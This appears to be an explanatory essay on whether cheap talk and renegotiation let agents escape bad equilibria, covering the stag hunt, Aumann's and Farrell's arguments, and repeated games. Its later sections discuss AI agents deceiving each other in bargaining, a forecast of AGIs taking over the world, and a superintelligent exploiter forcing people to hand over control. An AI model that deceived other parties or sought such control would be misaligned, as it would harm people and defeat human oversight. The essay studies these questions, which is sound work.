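# Whether cheap talk and renegotiation let capable agents escape bad equilibria

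## Bad equilibria, cheap talk and renegotiation: the basic ideas

In game theory, a bad equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, although every player would be better off in another equilibrium of the same game. In the standard example, two hunters each catch hares. Both would prefer to bring down a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, so both keep to hares. Game theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether talking before the hunt is enough to get the hunters to cooperate on the stag.

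Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent agents to talk their way out of bad equilibria. Others point out that when agents can announce anything without penalty, an announcement may be no evidence of what its sender will do. Another worry is that agents who can always renegotiate their way out of a bad outcome can no longer use it as a threat, and many good outcomes depend on such threats. Agents may also disagree about which good outcome to choose when several are available.

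AI agents from different developers may meet in this position, with no shared history or common authority, but able to exchange messages easily. If talk reliably gets such agents out of bad equilibria, developers can leave coordination to them. If it does not, developers have to do some of that work before the agents meet. In Jesse Clifton's model of AI deployment, the developers are the players.

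### The stag hunt

In 1754, Rousseau described a man who leaves his post in a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives this story the following payoffs, taken from the game theorist Robert Aumann. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

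A hare hunter gets 8 rather than 7 when the other goes after the stag, because there is then no competition for the hares.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, because one who switches to hare gets 8 instead of 9. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, because one who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 7. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, they are not in equilibrium, because the stag hunter would gain by switching to hare. There is also an equilibrium in which both hunters choose at random, but Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, sets it aside as arguably irrelevant to how people behave in this game.

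Suppose a hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then yields 9*p* on average, while hunting hare yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good only if 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, that is, if *p* ≥ 7/8. A hunter who is 80 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag should still choose hare, which yields 7.8 on average against 7.2 for stag. The threshold is high because choosing stag over hare gains one point if the other hunts stag but loses seven if the other hunts hare.

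Both-stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Both-hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either one. Here, hare earns 7.5 against such an opponent and stag earns 4.5. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use an equivalent test for two players, which multiplies what each player would lose by departing alone and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. Each hunter would lose 7 by departing from both-hare, for a product of 49, and 1 by departing from both-stag, for a product of 1.

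Payoff dominance and risk dominance do not always conflict. If a lone stag hunter got 6.5 instead of 0, both-hare would still be an equilibrium, but stag would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded one third, and both-stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The case for talk is therefore easiest to make in stag hunts with a small penalty for misplaced trust, and the 9/8/7/0 game is a hard test of it.

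John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the two criteria in a 1988 book, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification was questionable. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate their own doubts with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent confident that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

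People do get stuck in bad equilibria. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had volunteers at the University of Manchester play a stag hunt of this kind for ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. Without communication, pairs reached the better equilibrium only 5.5 per cent of the time.

Decisions about war can have the same structure. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes two generals who each choose war or peace. Each gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other gets 0. A general should choose peace only if he thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will too. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, thought peace was the likeliest result between rational players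 who were certain of each other's payoffs, but that a little nervousness could destroy it. He gave the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

### What cheap talk adds to a game

Cheap talk consists of messages that bind no one, can't be verified and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin warn against reading "cheap" as "pointless", because a listener who acts on a message affects both players' payoffs.

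Talk adds a stage before the game. Suppose that the hunters first announce "stag" or "hare" at the same time and then choose what to hunt. A strategy now specifies what to announce and what to hunt after each possible pair of announcements. In one equilibrium of this longer game, the hunters use talk to coordinate on stag. Each announces stag, hunts the stag if both announced it, and otherwise hunts hares. A hunter who follows this plan gets 9. Neither gains by deviating, because announcing hare would send both after hares, for 7, and hunting hares after both announced stag would give 8.

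But both hunters may go after hares whatever anyone announces. If the other hunter will ignore your message, nothing you say can change what happens, and your best reply is to hunt hare too. You may as well say anything, so the other hunter is right to ignore you. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

Any equilibrium of a game without talk is still an equilibrium if the players first say what they like and then ignore it. Adding cheap talk therefore removes none of the original equilibria, including the bad ones. More rounds of talk do not change this. Crawford finds that the stag hunt still has several equilibria with many rounds of two-way messages, as it does with one, even when he considers only equilibria in which the players understand words in their ordinary sense.

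This is a fairly weak result about what is possible. A babbling equilibrium exists even when two friends with identical interests are choosing a restaurant, and friends do not usually ignore each other's suggestions. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd when the players share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. But their view relies on an assumption about how people use words, which is not part of the definition of equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten drew the opposite lesson, in a passage that Clark and colleagues quote: "Free communication among the players in itself may not help." They held that players reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium only if they already consider it part of rationality to prefer that equilibrium. Aumann went further for the 9/8/7/0 game, arguing in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a hunter would announce stag even if he intended to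 chase hares.

### Repetition, punishment and the folk theorem

The good outcome in the stag hunt is an equilibrium that can be difficult to reach, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it is not an equilibrium at all. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A promise to cooperate does not change this, because the player who made it still does better by breaking it.

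Repetition can create the good equilibrium that a single round lacks. Suppose that the same two players meet in round after round without end. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. A patient player has a δ close to 1. If a player earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the average payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

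The factor (1 − δ) puts the total on the scale of a single round, so a payoff of 2 in every round has an average of 2.

Suppose both players plan to cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps to the plan averages 2. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 from then on, for an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. This is no more than 2 when δ is at least 1/2, so the threat of punishment is then enough to sustain cooperation.

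A punishment deters only if the players would go through with it. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gives an example in which they might not. In each round Rowena divides a sum either evenly, for 10 each, or greedily, for 100 to herself and 1 to Colin. Colin simultaneously either acquiesces or punishes, and punishing leaves both with nothing. He threatens to punish for ever if Rowena is greedy even once. If she is greedy, she gets 100 once and nothing afterwards, a discounted average of 100(1 − δ) per round, so she divides evenly if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a fragile one, because if Rowena did turn greedy, Colin would have to give up a positive payoff in every later round for nothing in return.

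Subgame perfection excludes threats of this sort. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because defecting is each player's best reply to a defector. Aumann repairs the Rowena and Colin example by shortening Colin's punishment and adding a second one to enforce it. Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has become unprofitable, and if he fails to punish her, she punishes him by dividing greedily.

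With such devices, patient players can sustain almost anything. Several game theorists suspected this in the 1950s, before anyone had a general proof, and the result became known as the folk theorem. The version that matters most here is in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986). A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that δ is close enough to 1. They assumed that the players can condition their actions on a random signal that both can see. If either player departs from the plan, each holds the other down for a fixed number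 of rounds, and then both return to the plan. Any departure during the punishment restarts it.

Repeating a game lets players reach more good outcomes, but it also adds many more bad ones that they can get stuck in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1, so patient players can sustain an average of 2 each, barely more than 1 each, or nearly 2.5 for one player and scarcely more than 1 for the other. In the stag hunt, the minimax payoff is 7, and patient hunters can settle into an equilibrium with any common average from 7 to 9. Hunting hare forever is still one of these equilibria.

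### Renegotiation

Ray (2006) opens *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* by asking why players would stay in a bad equilibrium when they could agree on a better one. His first answer is that the theory assumes rational individuals, and individual rationality does not justify choosing the equilibrium that is best for the group. His second is that bad equilibria serve as the punishments that sustain good ones. Players might agree at the start on a plan that includes punishments, then end all communication. Ray asks what happens if they cannot end it.

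Renegotiation means that players agree, after play has begun, to change what their strategies prescribe for the remaining rounds. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, imagine non-binding negotiations before the first round and after every round, between negotiators competent enough never to settle for one credible agreement when another is better for both. Suppose that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has cheated and the plan now calls for both to defect forever. Both would do better to ignore the cheating and resume cooperating. But if both can foresee this, a player who cheats gets 3 in one round and 2 in every round after, which is better than 2 in every round, so the original plan no longer deters cheating.

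A small game of Ray's shows the mechanism in two rounds. Each player chooses A, B or C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing C. Both choosing A is not, because either player could switch to B and get 5. Over two rounds, the players can both choose A in the first round if they agree to choose B in the second when both complied and C when anyone did not. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the plan holds when δ is at least 1/2. The punishment is subgame-perfect because both choosing C is an equilibrium of the single round.

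If the players can talk again between the rounds, they will agree on B whatever happened in the first, because both prefer 3 to 1. Cheating then carries no penalty, so the players have no reason to choose A in the first round, and the most they can sustain is B twice. Some punishments avoid this problem because they hurt the cheater without hurting the player who punishes. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never both prefer one of its continuations to another.

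Leaving a bad equilibrium and sustaining a good one are thus separate problems, and an ability that solves one can make the other worse. A stag hunt played once raises only the problem of leaving, because once each hunter is confident that the other will hunt stag, neither needs a threat to do the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who have already agreed to cooperate still need something to deter cheating. Ray's game contains both problems. Players who can always agree to leave both-C earn 3 each in the first round, whereas players who cannot would earn 4.

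## The case that capable agents will talk their way to a better outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written that he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational, "hyperintelligent" beings with common knowledge about each other would have no choice but to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although both would do better by cooperating. Common knowledge means that each knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. He suspected that the two could work out "Something Else Which Is Not That".

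The usual argument for defecting takes the other player's choice as given. If both players follow it, they end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Yudkowsky comments in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, "If only you'd both been less wise!"

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* drops the assumption that the two choices are independent. A player treats its decision as the output of a computation that the other player may also be running. If both run the same program on the same problem, they make the same choice. If both also know this, then with the payoffs used earlier, each is choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperation can still be better when the players' reasoning is not identical. Suppose that, whichever action you choose, the other player's reasoning leads to the same action with probability *q*. Cooperating yields 2*q* on average and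 defecting yields *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 3/4.

If this is right, agents who know that they reason alike do not need to talk. In the stag hunt, two identical reasoners would be choosing between payoffs of 9 and 7. Yudkowsky's claim goes further than escape from a bad equilibrium, because mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium in the standard sense. But the claim applies only to agents who already know a great deal about each other. A stranger can say "I reason as you do" without penalty, and one who plans to defect has good reason to say it.

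Agents that can inspect each other are in a better position. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, study programs that can read each other's source code before they play. One such program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two of these programs meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Because the system can prove this conditional, it can also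 prove that both programs cooperate, so each program finds a proof and cooperates.

These programs provably cooperate, and no opponent can trick them with a false promise, because they rely on code and ignore promises. But the result depends on verification, so it does not apply to agents who can only exchange messages, or who cannot tell whether the code they have received is the code the other agent will run.

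In a discussion of how agents should divide a gain, Yudkowsky proposed a rule for answering unfair offers but agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, and had no good way to derive one from first principles. He still expects agents above some minimum level of sophistication to find one.

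One critic of this expectation notes that as a Go program improves, it finds humans easier to beat, but not copies of itself. Similarly, agents that become better at finding agreements may also become better at tricking each other to get a larger share. Concluding that their ability to agree will grow faster than their ability to trick each other requires a further assumption.

### The deal that everyone prefers

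A more general argument for optimism requires no new decision theory. An equilibrium is bad, by definition, if there is another equilibrium that every player prefers. Any player can propose the better one, so agents that can find and describe it should move to it.

Jamison (2020), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, starts from the intuition that players who can talk freely "would be foolish to agree on an inefficient outcome". In his model, players can send as many messages as they like before they act, and he assumes as little as he can about which messages they find credible. Talk then leads them to a Nash equilibrium, but to show that this equilibrium is efficient, Jamison also has to assume that the players use the talking stage optimally.

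Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, reach a similar result for players who want to coordinate but do not know how much the other values each outcome. They consider only equilibria that leave the players nothing to renegotiate before they act. In every such equilibrium, the players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome both prefer whenever there is one. They tell each other which outcome they prefer, but not how strongly. The result describes what agents would achieve if they kept negotiating until they had nothing left to renegotiate. It does not show whether real agents would do so, because Heller and Kuzmics build that behavior into their definition.

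The argument assumes, among other things, that the agents have common knowledge of the payoffs. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe two firms that each consider an investment costing 90, which returns 100 only if both invest, so each would gain 10 if they invested together. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. The second firm can then expect at best 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90, a loss of 10, so it stays out. The first firm then stays out as well, even if its cost is only 90. Without talk, the firms never reach the better outcome, though it is available four times out of five. Talk can remove the second firm's doubt only if a first firm with high costs would admit to them.

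The players also need a shared language. Under what Farrell and Rabin call the rich-language assumption, a listener may disbelieve a message but will understand it. In their example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they have to guess, they may both head for the station because it is the obvious meeting place, and get a payoff of 1 each. If Susan can say "I'm off to Eatery 2", they get 3 each, because she has no reason to mislead Roberto and he has no reason to go anywhere else.

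It is harder to assume that players will agree on which deal to make. Susan and Roberto are happy with any good restaurant, but many players have a preference. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, and one outing gives them payoffs of 2 and 1 while another gives them 1 and 2. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found that talk improves coordination in such games but cannot guarantee it if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

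Long conversations do limit how bad the outcome can be. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, proved that if players are in equilibrium and talk for long enough, each gets at least as much as in the efficient equilibrium he likes least. He rejected the stronger claim that talk always leads to an efficient equilibrium. In the evening out, the minimum is 1, because either person can give up and let the other choose. In the equilibrium where both choose at random and neither outing is favoured, they average only 2/3. In the stag hunt, the only efficient equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, so each hunter is guaranteed at least 9. Rabin assumed that players believe the literal meaning of messages unless the speaker's incentives give them a reason not to. Crawford assumed only that the hunters understand the words, and found that bad equilibria of the stag hunt survive many rounds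 of talk.

Even hunters who understand each other perfectly and want the same deal need to trust the reply. A hunter loses nothing by answering "agreed", but loses seven points by hunting the stag alone. The efficiency argument explains why both would welcome the proposal, but not why either should be 7/8 sure that the other will act on it.

### Farrell's argument from self-commitment

The economist Joseph Farrell gave a reason for that trust in *Communication, Coordination, and Nash Equilibrium* (1988). He argued that an announcement is credible if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. He and Rabin later called such a message self-committing.

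Suppose one hunter, Artemis, tells the other, Calliope, "I will hunt stag." Calliope can reason as follows. If I believe her, my best reply is to hunt stag, which gets me 9 instead of 8. If Artemis expects me to believe her, she expects me to hunt stag. She will then get 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she will keep it.

The announcement "I will hunt hare" passes the same test. If Calliope believes it, she will hunt hare, and Artemis will then get 7 by hunting hare and nothing by hunting stag. Artemis can therefore expect Calliope to believe either announcement. Artemis gets 9 if she announces stag and 7 if she announces hare, so she announces stag and both hunt it.

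Baliga and Morris give the condition formally. Let *g*₁(*a*, *b*) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker does *a* and the listener does *b*, and let *b*₂(*a*) be the listener's best reply to *a*. The action *a* is self-committing if

*g*₁(*a*, *b*₂(*a*)) > *g*₁(*a*′, *b*₂(*a*)) for every other action *a*′.

In the stag hunt, this means comparing 9 with 8. Setting aside ties, the condition holds exactly when *a* and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails the condition because the speaker always does better by breaking the promise. Farrell's argument therefore applies to agreements to play an equilibrium, but not to the bare promises that Yudkowsky's two beings would need.

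If self-commitment is enough for credibility, players who know each other's payoffs should always be able to coordinate on an equilibrium that is best for everyone, as Baliga and Morris note. But Calliope's reasoning depends on her believing Artemis, which she would not do in a babbling equilibrium. Aumann also objects that Artemis would like Calliope to believe "stag" whether or not it is true, so the message is not self-signalling.

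Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, make the missing premise explicit. They assume it is common ground between the players that a listener believes whatever can be believed. In their model the speaker first announces a set of possible messages, such as "I will tell you whether I am going to hunt stag or hare", and then sends one of them. The set is credible if, in some equilibrium, the speaker would act truthfully after every message in it and the listener would believe each one. Both hunting messages meet this condition, so the speaker can always secure 9 by using them, and every equilibrium that respects the premise ends with both players hunting stag. The speaker may not have to say anything, because if both know that Artemis could have announced stag and that Calliope would have believed her, Calliope can infer the plan from silence.

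Under this premise the hunters must coordinate, but the result does not extend to every game. Schlag and Vida construct one in which a single equilibrium is best for both players and talk still does not help. The speaker's possible actions in the different equilibria overlap, so no truthful message can rule out the good equilibrium, and the only credible set of messages conveys nothing. They regard such cases as exceptions. Talk succeeds if the speaker's favourite equilibrium and some other equilibrium use different actions and neither involves randomising.

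The timing of the message also matters. Suppose Artemis has already set out after hares, unseen, before she speaks to Calliope. She gets 8 if Calliope believes that she is hunting stag and 7 if Calliope goes after hares too, so she will lie and say she is hunting stag. Even if Calliope believes her, Artemis has already made her own move and can't change it. Schlag and Vida find that talk at this stage rules out none of the stag hunt's equilibria. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Farrell calling Aumann's criticism "compelling" if the speaker chooses the move before the message. If the message comes first, Farrell wrote, "matters are rather unclear".

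### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts about AI, has considered a world taken over by artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems that match or surpass people at most tasks. If AGIs were only as good as humans at dealing with each other, he thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that they would "talk it over, squabble a bit", perhaps fight here and there, create and enforce norms, and eventually form a stable government. He expects AGIs to be much better at this than humans by default.

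This claim is about what usually happens, so a few failed negotiations would not refute it. Farrell and Rabin take a similar position on people. They suspect that talk would help a lot in getting Artemis and Calliope to hunt the stag, but they argue that even unlimited talk does not reliably produce an efficient outcome.

Kokotajlo's main evidence is human society, which mostly functions even though he grants that people are pretty bad at resisting threats and settling disputes. He notes that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. The example supports his forecast of a stable order, but it isn't evidence that talk alone would produce one, because governments suppress kidnapping through their power to punish kidnappers.

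Kokotajlo's optimism also depends on what kind of agents AGIs turn out to be. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), he worried about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, even those made in bad faith, which rewards whoever commits to a threat first. He now thinks realistic agents will rarely start out like this, because evolution, culture or training will have given them defences against exploitation. Where many agents refuse to give in, a bully can expect damaging fights and has less reason to make threats. AGIs could also learn from the norms of fairness that different human cultures have developed, or postpone thinking about hostile agents until they have found better ways to bargain.

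Kokotajlo is not very confident in any of this. AGIs that defer to humans may handle threats no better than humans do, and developers may build, knowingly or not, the narrow kind of agent that he worried about in 2019. He also fears that humans will handle threats worse in future, because the threats will be unlike past ones. Another participant in the discussion objected that human exploiters must keep their victims alive and fairly content to profit from their work, whereas a superintelligent exploiter might force its victims to hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a real difference from present-day exploitation. He considers a stable settlement by far the most likely outcome, but the remaining risk unacceptably high.

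## Aumann's objection: an announcement may prove nothing

Jamison notes that a common defence of Nash equilibrium is that it picks out the agreements people can keep without a court. If players talk beforehand and agree on an equilibrium, none of them gains by breaking the agreement alone, so the agreement enforces itself. Robert Aumann attacked this defence in his 1990 paper *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, using the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0 as his example.

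Suppose Artemis privately plans to hunt hare. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope hunts hare too, so she would like Calliope to hunt stag. If announcing "stag" makes that more likely, she will announce it. A hunter who plans to hunt stag will say the same thing, because she gets 9 with Calliope's help and nothing without it. Calliope hears "stag" either way, so she learns only that Artemis wants her to hunt stag, which she already knew from the payoffs. Clark and colleagues imagine the listener thinking, "He would say that anyway." Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

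A calculation shows how much honesty Calliope would need. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that Artemis plans to hunt stag. If both kinds of hunter always announce "stag", the chance is still 1/2 after the announcement, and Calliope needs 7/8 before stag is worth the risk. If instead a fraction *h* of hare hunters admit that they are hunting hare, the probability that a hunter who says "stag" means it is

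½ / (½ + ½(1 − *h*)) = 1/(2 − *h*).

This reaches 7/8 only when *h* is at least 6/7. At least six out of seven hare hunters would have to tell the truth, although each would do better by lying.

### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

Farrell argued that Calliope has reason to believe Artemis because "stag" is self-committing, meaning that if Calliope believes it, Artemis will want to carry it out. Aumann objected that the message fails a different condition, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then.

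Farrell and Rabin introduce the condition with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, but the employer does not. The employer can give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can take her word for it. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. On Aumann's view, a player who plans to hunt hare is like a low-ability applicant in the second case, because both would rather hide the truth.

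Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, give a formal version of the condition, which they take from Baliga and Morris. With *g*₁ again standing for the speaker's payoff and *b*₂(*a*) for the listener's best reply to *a*, a game is self-signalling if, for every action *a* open to the speaker,

*g*₁(*a*, *b*₂(*a*)) ≥ *g*₁(*a*, *b*) for every reply *b*.

A message is self-committing if the speaker would not want to change her own action, given the listener's reply. It is self-signalling if she would not want a different reply, given her own action. A stag hunter who tells the truth gets 9, the most she can get. A hare hunter gets 7 if she tells the truth, but 8 if she says "stag" and is believed. This incentive to lie makes "stag" suspect even when an honest hunter says it.

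Farrell and Rabin find the same problem in cartels. Suppose two firms have been competing period after period, and one proposes that both cut output to raise prices, with a return to competition if either cheats. If the firms are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to keep producing at full volume would make the same proposal, because it profits for one period while its rival cuts output. The proposal would be self-signalling if cheating led to a punishment sufficiently worse than the original competition, because a firm that planned to cheat would then prefer not to make the proposal.

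### Changing the 8 to a 7

The objection depends on a single payoff. Suppose that a hare hunter gets 7 whatever the other hunter does, perhaps because there are plenty of hares for both:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Hare** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis plans to hunt hare, she no longer cares what Calliope does, so she has nothing to gain by deceiving her. Clark and colleagues point out that Aumann's argument does not apply to games like this one, and they designed their experiment to compare games where it applies with games where it doesn't.

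The change removes the motive for lying, but most of the risk in hunting stag remains. Calliope should hunt stag only if 9*p* ≥ 7, so she needs to be about 78 per cent sure that Artemis will too, compared with 87.5 per cent before. Both-hare is still risk-dominant, because the product of the two players' losses from departing alone is 49 for both-hare and 4 for both-stag.

At a payoff of 7, however, a hare hunter still has no positive reason to be honest. She is indifferent, and might say "stag" out of habit or politeness. If the payoff fell to 6, say because a lone stag hunter frightened off some of the hares, she would want Calliope to know the truth and stay away from the stag. At any payoff above 7 she would rather lie, even to gain only a hundredth of a point. Aumann's argument depends on whether she gains by lying, but not on how much.

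### The effect on equilibrium theory

Two works from 1988 already respond to the argument Aumann published in 1990. Farrell's paper on self-commitment drew on earlier personal communication about the point, according to Schlag and Vida. Harsanyi and Selten's book on choosing between equilibria cites Aumann's example to illustrate the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance, as Charness (1998) notes in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*.

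Harsanyi and Selten doubted that talk would help, so they built payoff dominance into their definition of rationality, under which two rational hunters would hunt the stag without talking. Clark and colleagues see Aumann's influence in this decision.

Harsanyi had agreed all along that talk might achieve nothing, but he later gave up the idea that rational players would reach the better equilibrium anyway. In a 1995 paper that Charness quotes, he wrote that "further reflection on the Aumann (1990) arguments has convinced me" to choose between equilibria by risk dominance alone. In the 9/8/7/0 game, that means both hunters go after hares.

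Harsanyi's new rule applies to more games than Aumann's argument does. Risk dominance also selects both-hare in the version of the game where a hare hunter always gets 7, and there a hare hunter has no reason to lie. Someone who accepts everything Aumann said could still expect talk to work in that game. To reject payoff dominance there too, Harsanyi needed another reason, such as how much a stag hunter loses if the other player hunts hare.

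The argument also affects other theories of equilibrium selection. Clark and colleagues mention coalition-proofness, which excludes outcomes that a group of players could improve on through an agreement its members would keep. It is appealing partly because we expect players who agree on a better equilibrium to stick to it, and Aumann's example casts doubt on that.

### Which comes first, the message or the decision

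Farrell granted Aumann's point only for the case where Artemis decides what to hunt before she speaks. In that case, the point can be proved. Whether Artemis has chosen stag or hare, she wants to send the message that makes Calliope most likely to hunt stag. If two messages differed in their effect on Calliope, Artemis would never send the less effective one. So no message she would send can tell Calliope which animal she has chosen.

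The proof fails if Artemis speaks before deciding what to hunt, because she has no plan to hide yet. Once she has said "stag", she will want to keep her word if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag. If she thinks the chance is only even, lying gets her 7.5 on average and keeping her word gets her 4.5, while admitting that she was hunting hare would have got her 7. So if she gains by saying "stag" and then hunting hare, she must think that Calliope may trust her but not be sure of it.

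When Schlag and Vida assume that listeners believe messages whenever they can, talk guarantees the stag only if the message comes first. In another of their games, the results are the other way round. The speaker chooses T, M or B, the listener chooses L, N or R, and each of them gets the payoff shown:

| | L | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| **M** | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 4 | −2 | 3 |

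Since the players' interests are identical, a speaker who has already moved has no reason to lie about it. If she reports her move truthfully, the listener can choose the best reply, and they get 5 each. But if she speaks before moving, she would not keep some of the announcements she could make. If the listener believed "I will play M" and chose R, she would switch to B and get 3 instead of 2. If the listener believed "I will play B" and chose L, she would switch to T and get 5 instead of 4. Schlag and Vida require the speaker to be willing to honour every message she might have sent, so they find that talking before moving does not guarantee the good outcome here. It does guarantee that outcome under a weaker test, which allows the listener to be wrong about what the speaker will do after an unexpected message.

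Schlag and Vida conclude that self-signalling is irrelevant to talk about intentions. It matters when someone reports what she has already done, whereas self-commitment matters when she announces what she will do. If they are right, Aumann applied a test for reports to a promise. But their conclusion assumes that listeners believe whatever they can, which is close to what Aumann disputes.

People often speak when they have only partly made up their minds, and a listener may not know how firmly. Schlag and Vida leave this case for later work, but a simple version is easy to solve for the stag hunt. Suppose Artemis may already have committed to hunting hares. If she hasn't, she is undecided and will keep her word if Calliope trusts her. She will say "stag" in either case. Calliope can still reasonably trust her if the chance that she has already committed to hares is at most one in eight.

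### What the argument establishes

Aumann's argument shows that Calliope may learn nothing from hearing "stag", but it does not rule out that she learns something. The game with talk has both a babbling equilibrium and one in which the hunters believe each other, and Charness calls both belief and disbelief "internally consistent". Crawford finds the same two possibilities when only one hunter speaks: she says "stag" and hunts stag, or she says "hare" and hunts hare.

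Crawford objects that Aumann assumes the players' beliefs are already settled on one equilibrium, when the whole problem is their uncertainty about each other. He thinks few people would assume that an announcement influences no one, and that assuming this "goes far beyond rationality". This seems logically right, since a rational Calliope can allow some chance that Artemis means what she says, but it doesn't show that her confidence would reach 7/8.

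The amount of information that talk conveys is also a poor measure of whether it succeeds. In the equilibrium where talk leads both hunters to hunt stag, they always announce "stag", so neither learns anything unexpected. The talk matters because of what they would do if one of them said "hare". Talk can also be informative and still lead to a bad outcome. Schlag and Vida describe an equilibrium in which the hunters choose at random after one particular message and both hunt hare after any other. With Aumann's payoffs, each hunts stag with probability 7/8 after the first message and gets 7.875 on average. Calliope learns a good deal from the message about what Artemis will do, yet both hunters get less than the 9 they would get by hunting stag together.

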